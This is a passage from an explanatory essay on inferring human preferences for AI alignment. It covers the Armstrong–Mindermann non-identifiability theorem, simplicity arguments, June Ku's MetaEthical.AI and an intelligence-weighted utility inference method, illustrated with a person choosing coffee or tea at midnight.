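A friend of Clara's would probably choose the bad-habit explanation, but all four predict the same behaviour, and so do many others. One could attribute any wish to Clara and say that a flaw in her planner keeps her from ever acting on it.

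A utility function is identifiable if only one fits the evidence, apart from harmless differences such as a change of scale. If an agent is perfectly rational, watching it in enough different situations can make its utility function identifiable. This doesn't work if we don't know how rational the agent is, because the four explanations predict the same behavior in every situation, including ones that never arise.

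The ambiguity matters to anyone who wants to help Clara. A machine might bring her a midnight drink, which is worth 1 to her if it is the one she wants and 0 otherwise. If the machine brings coffee with probability p, its expected loss is p if she wants tea and 1 − p if she wants coffee. One of these is always at least 1/2, so the machine can't guarantee a lower expected loss than it would get by tossing a coin. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general version of this result by Tom Everitt and colleagues. Whatever an assistant does, under some reward function it loses at least half as much as the worst possible assistant could.

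### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

When explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the shortest program for a person's policy is 1,000,000 bits long. A planner and a reward that fit the person give the policy when the planner is applied to the reward, a step that might take another 10 bits. The planner and reward together must therefore take at least 999,990 bits, or there would be a shorter program for the policy.

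But one can also start from the policy and build the rational explanation with a short instruction that assigns 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, then picks the action with the highest number. The anti-rational and indifferent explanations are just as easy to build. If each instruction takes 20 bits, each explanation takes at most 1,000,020 bits. No explanation can be more than 30 bits shorter than that, which is a negligible difference at this scale.

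Simplicity also fails to distinguish an explanation from its opposite. If we reverse the sign of every reward in the bad-habit explanation and have the planner reverse it back, the explanation gets only a few bits longer. Clara's behavior is the same under the new explanation, but she wants the opposite of what her friend thinks she wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that sensible explanations are longer than the three artificial ones, because they have to specify which choices were mistakes and how bad those mistakes were. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation would have to include the size of such biases. This part of the argument is a conjecture, but the problem with opposites doesn't depend on it.

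The length of the shortest program for a person's behaviour doesn't determine where the planner ends and the reward begins, even if the program has a separate part for goals. It might have such a part, because goals can make descriptions shorter. In a hockey match, for example, knowing which goal each team is attacking explains why all the players change direction after the teams switch ends. But in the indifferent explanation, that same program, including the part for goals, is all planner.

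Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. Armstrong and Mindermann show that artificial explanations remain simple even if the measure also counts the time a program takes to run. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three artificial explanations in the table, but probably not mixtures of them. One could design a programming language in which the right explanation is a single symbol, but one would have to know the right explanation first.

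Another idea is to have a machine-learning system learn a person's biases and reward together. Rohin Shah writes, in a note to Armstrong's summary of the theorem, that this can't be done "without more assumptions." Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. De Font-Reaulx makes one when he argues that human values have a rational structure, which would let an observer infer some values from others. The theorem shows that an observer couldn't establish such an assumption from behaviour alone, but not that he is wrong.

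### Inside Alice's poker program

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which looking inside an agent helps. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house. Only four tens would beat her. Bob is unlikely to have them, but he has been playing very confidently. She decides to call, which means matching his bet and comparing hands. She may be calling because she wants the money and expects to win, or because she wants Bob, expects to lose, and hopes that a big win will flatter him.

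If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read her code. In one version, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above 50%. In another, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if the chance is below 50%. The first program seems to want money and the second seems to want Bob, although both call on this hand.

This works only if the names in the code mean what they appear to mean, and a brain's variables don't come with names. Without names, the program in which Alice seems to want Bob to win computes a number from his behaviour and calls if the number is below 0.5. If the number is Alice's chance of winning, she is trying to lose. If it is Bob's chance of winning, she thinks confident players are bluffing and wants their money. The observer can't determine what she wants without determining what she believes.

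If Alice is human, we would look at what else she does, such as how she responds when Bob flirts with her or what she tells her closest friends. *Figuring out what Alice wants*, a follow-up essay by Armstrong, accepts that this would usually settle the question, but says it would do so only because we already assume a great deal about how people work. An agent could want Bob and still behave, in every situation, like someone who wants money, though we would not consider such an agent human.

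### June Ku's MetaEthical.AI

June Ku has tried to write the necessary assumptions into a program called MetaEthical.AI, which is meant to define what an AI should aim at if it is to act on human values. As Ku explains in *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, the program starts from a complete causal model of the world and the adult human brains in it, and assumes unlimited computation.

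The program first identifies the decision algorithm that a brain runs. The algorithm's steps must correspond to states of the brain and lead to one another in the same way that those states cause one another. Ku bases this requirement on the philosopher David Chalmers's account of when a physical system carries out a computation.

Suppose that at midnight one group of cells in Clara's brain holds the number 5 for coffee, another holds 3 for tea, and a third makes her reach for the drink with the higher number. An algorithm that compares two numbers mirrors this arrangement. A list that contains the entry "midnight: coffee" gives the same answer, but the requirement excludes it because it doesn't mirror the arrangement. If someone raised the number for tea to 6, Clara would take the tea, and nothing in the list corresponds to that change.

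Many algorithms could mirror the same brain at different levels of detail. Ku's program therefore looks for one that also compresses the brain's behaviour well and is charitable, meaning it describes the person as coherent and reasonably good at getting what they want. Like MacDermott and colleagues, Ku draws here on Daniel Dennett's view of when a system has goals.

The program then works out what the algorithm's symbols refer to. The simplest symbols are sensations, which refer only to their own occurrence. Other symbols combine sensations through logic and causation, so a thought about "the cause of this warmth and this smell" can refer to a cup of coffee.

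One reader objected that what a system wants can depend on what it is connected to. A thermostat contains a metal spring that bends with temperature and works a switch. The thermostat warms the room if the switch controls a heater and cools it if the switch controls an air conditioner, even though the spring is the same. Ku replied that very simple systems refer only to their own sensory states, and that a system comes to refer to outside things by reasoning about what causes its sensations. This plausibly explains how Clara can think about coffee. It also implies that a thermostat has no goal concerning the room, which may be right.

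### Correcting Clara by her own standards

After finding what a person currently values, Ku's program works out what the person would value after making better decisions about what to value. Ku calls people's standards for such decisions higher-order criteria. For example, Clara may think she should give up a craving if it makes her lose something she cares about more.

The program simulates many ways a person's thinking could continue and combines the resulting values. It gives more weight to continuations that better satisfy the person's own criteria and introduce less distortion, such as from noise or bias. Suppose one simulated Clara stops wanting midnight coffee because she realises she values sleep more, and another stops because she happened to drink a bad cup. The first Clara should count for more.

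Another reader asked how the program could recognise a distortion, since what is a bias in one person may be a matter of taste in another. Ku answered that a distortion is any change in values that doesn't come from satisfying the person's higher-order criteria. If a criterion seems doubtful, only the person's other criteria can overrule it. This makes Clara the judge of her own mistakes, which is more attractive than leaving the decision to her friend or to a programmer. But the program finds her criteria by the same rules that it uses to find her desire for coffee, so if those rules give the wrong desires, they may give the wrong criteria too.

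Ku's program also combines the values of different people. A reader pointed out that in doing so it only ranked outcomes, so it couldn't decide between a middling outcome and an even chance of the best or the worst. Ku agreed that it should rank lotteries over outcomes instead, which is how Ramsey and von Neumann solved the same problem.

Even with a perfect scan, nobody could run the program on a brain, because it would take an astronomically long time. Ku knows of only one part that no computer could calculate exactly, the length of the shortest program, and an approximation could replace it. At one point Ku had automated tests for about 42% of the procedures, mostly the easier ones. MetaEthical.AI is therefore better understood as a proposed definition of a person's values than as a method of measuring them. A definition precise enough to program is still useful, because readers can find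 specific faults in it, as they did with the lotteries.

### Finding a person in a model of the world

A related proposal, adapted from the work of the AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy, starts with an AI that has learned a detailed model of the world, including the AI's operator. The idea is to search the model for computations that are good at pursuing goals, pick out the operator from among them, and infer the operator's utility function.

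The proposal measures an agent's intelligence relative to a candidate utility function:

intelligence = −log₂(probability that a random policy does at least as well)

It then gives each candidate a weight proportional to

2^(intelligence − length of the utility function in bits)

A candidate scores well if the person is good at satisfying it and it takes few bits to write down.

Suppose Clara chooses between coffee and tea in 20 situations. She follows the rule "coffee before noon, tea afterwards" in 19 of them and breaks it at midnight. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible policies. Each corresponds to a candidate utility function that awards a point whenever Clara takes the drink it favours.

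| Candidate utility function | Policies that do at least as well as Clara's | Clara's intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| She wants whatever she takes | 1 | 20 |
| She wants coffee before noon and tea afterwards | 21 | 15.6 |
| She wants the opposite of whatever she takes | 1,048,576 | 0 |
| She wants nothing | 1,048,576 | 0 |

Describing a desire for the opposite takes about as many bits as describing a desire for whatever she picks, so it gets about a millionth of the weight. Wanting nothing takes very few bits to describe, but with enough situations the difference in intelligence outweighs that advantage. The method therefore eliminates the anti-rational and indifferent explanations. MacDermott and colleagues' goal-directedness score couldn't do this, because it was the same for a mouse that always ran to the cheese and one that always ran away from it.

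The method eliminates them by assuming that people are fairly good at getting what they want. This is consistent with the theorem, which shows only that such assumptions are necessary.

The assumption doesn't settle whether the midnight coffee was a mistake. Treating it as a mistake lowers Clara's intelligence by 4.4 bits. Treating it as a preference means adding an exception to the rule, and it takes about 4.3 bits just to specify one situation out of 20. The two explanations score nearly the same, so the result could depend on the programming language or on how much weight intelligence gets relative to simplicity. The proposal suggests finding the best weighting by experimenting on simple agents with known utility functions, but a weighting that works for them may not work for people.

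The measure of intelligence also depends only on what a computation would do, not on how it does it. The result is therefore a fitted utility, whereas Ku is looking for a represented one. This means the method could work even if people have no utility function in their heads. But it needs a way to go through every computation in the AI's model, which its proposers consider the difficult part. So far, they have tried the inference only on a very small example.

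### What the brain's structure can settle

Knowing a brain's structure gives an observer information that the theorem leaves out. A planner can take any reward as input, but a policy shows its output for only one. An observer who can find the state that holds the reward can change it and see what the planner does with other rewards. Raising the number for tea from 3 to 6 makes Clara take tea, so her choice depends on those numbers, which counts against any explanation in which she follows a fixed list.

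The anti-rational explanation passes the same test. We can interpret the 5 and the 3 as how much Clara likes each drink, so that the third group of cells picks the better one, or as how much she dislikes each drink, so that it picks the worse one. Both interpretations describe the same cells and connections and predict the same result for every intervention. The indifferent explanation can also pass if we call all three groups of cells the planner.

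Ku's requirement of charity excludes the interpretation in which Clara reliably gets what she hates. This seems reasonable, since a state counts as a desire partly because it tends to bring about what the agent desires. But the most charitable interpretation is that Clara is perfectly rational and wants to drink coffee at midnight and lie awake. An observer can conclude that she made a mistake only by limiting the charity, and her brain doesn't show where the limit should be.

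The other requirements can conflict as well. The reader who brought up the thermostat also imagined a being that could predict every particle in a person's brain. It would not need to attribute beliefs and desires to the person, since physics would give it better predictions. Ku prefers the description that best explains a brain's behaviour, so the reader asked whom it should be the best explanation for. He suggested that an AI should interpret people by their own standards for what counts as a belief or a desire.

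Ku answers that a desire is whatever state plays the right role, and that such states are real even if someone could predict the brain without mentioning them. Dietrich and List defend preferences in economics in much the same way. If everyone agreed on the role, whether a group of cells plays it would be a question of fact. People disagree about how to specify the role precisely enough to decide the difficult cases. The Sokoban network is a difficult case because its goal lay in the connections that recognise targets, and no stored number represented it.

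### Armstrong's view of preferences

Armstrong holds that even a simulation of every particle in a brain wouldn't be enough to determine its preferences. In the discussion of his essay *How an alien theory of mind might be unlearnable*, he calls preferences "an interpretation of that system, not a fact about that system". Some interpretations are much better than others, he says, but no observation could tell us which one is right. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, he imagines a superintelligent AI that can predict and manipulate people perfectly and still concludes that they are fully rational, and he says the AI "would not be wrong".

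Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is about policies, so it doesn't prove that a brain's structure leaves its preferences open. The two interpretations of Clara's cells give that stronger claim some support, but don't show that the two are equally good. Someone whose definition of a desire includes usefulness to the agent can reject one of them without further observation.

A reader of the essay objected that he knew what his preferences were, so a perfect simulation of his brain must contain that information. Armstrong replied that people interpret themselves and others with a shared theory of mind, and that an AI would have to learn that theory or be told where in the brain to find it. The reader eventually accepted that his example did not solve the problem, since the AI would still need to know which part of the simulation corresponds to the feeling of having a preference.

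Asking the person doesn't avoid the problem either. The essay describes an alien who studies humans and notices that they say different things in public and in private. Her own species is sincere when speaking publicly and with strong emotion, so she assumes that humans are too. When she sees people praise the powerful in public, mock them in private and then serve them obediently, she takes their obedience as confirmation that the praise was sincere. If someone calmly explains her mistake in private, she dismisses the explanation as insincere. She has excellent data and a consistent theory, but her assumption about which statements to trust is wrong.

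Despite this, Armstrong describes the problem as "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". People largely agree about when someone is angry, for example, and that being drunk makes people less rational. He proposes extracting the assumptions behind these judgments from people and giving them to the AI.

*Figuring out what Alice wants, part I* suggests looking for preferences in the partial models people form when they think about a situation. In these models, people label some actions or outcomes as better than others. An observer might find the models directly in the brain, or infer them from sincere statements or from regret, which shows that things didn't turn out as the person's model predicted. If Clara chose coffee and now wishes she had taken tea, her regret is evidence that the coffee was a mistake. An AI would then combine many such judgments into a utility function. According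 to *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*, it would start with preferences about preferences. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) explains that the AI would do most of the inference, but people would have to supply the right assumptions and definitions.

A critic in the discussion of *Figuring out what Alice wants* argued that finding people's assumptions is no easier than finding their preferences. Armstrong agreed, but didn't think either task was impossible. The critic also pointed out that a brain contains models of other people. If Clara imagines how much Bob would enjoy a coffee, her brain represents his preference as well as her own, and an observer needs a rule for telling them apart. The same problem arose with language models, which represent the preferences of whichever character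 they are playing.

Someone also has to decide whether reflexes count as values. Armstrong sensibly excludes them but includes people's attitudes towards their own reflexes. An observer with a perfect brain scan might therefore need fewer assumptions than one who only watches behaviour, as Armstrong expects, but would still need some.

### How far away such a description is

Neuroscientists can't yet provide the description of a human brain that Ku's program requires. In 2024, researchers published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. A wiring diagram also falls far short of a causal model, because it shows which neurons connect but not how each one responds to its inputs. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) discuss building detailed simulations from measurements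 of the brain's structure and activity, but they think relying on such simulations for AI safety is probably many years away and would use computing power very inefficiently.

Researchers already have a complete description of the Sokoban network, and they still had to decide for themselves what to call its goal.
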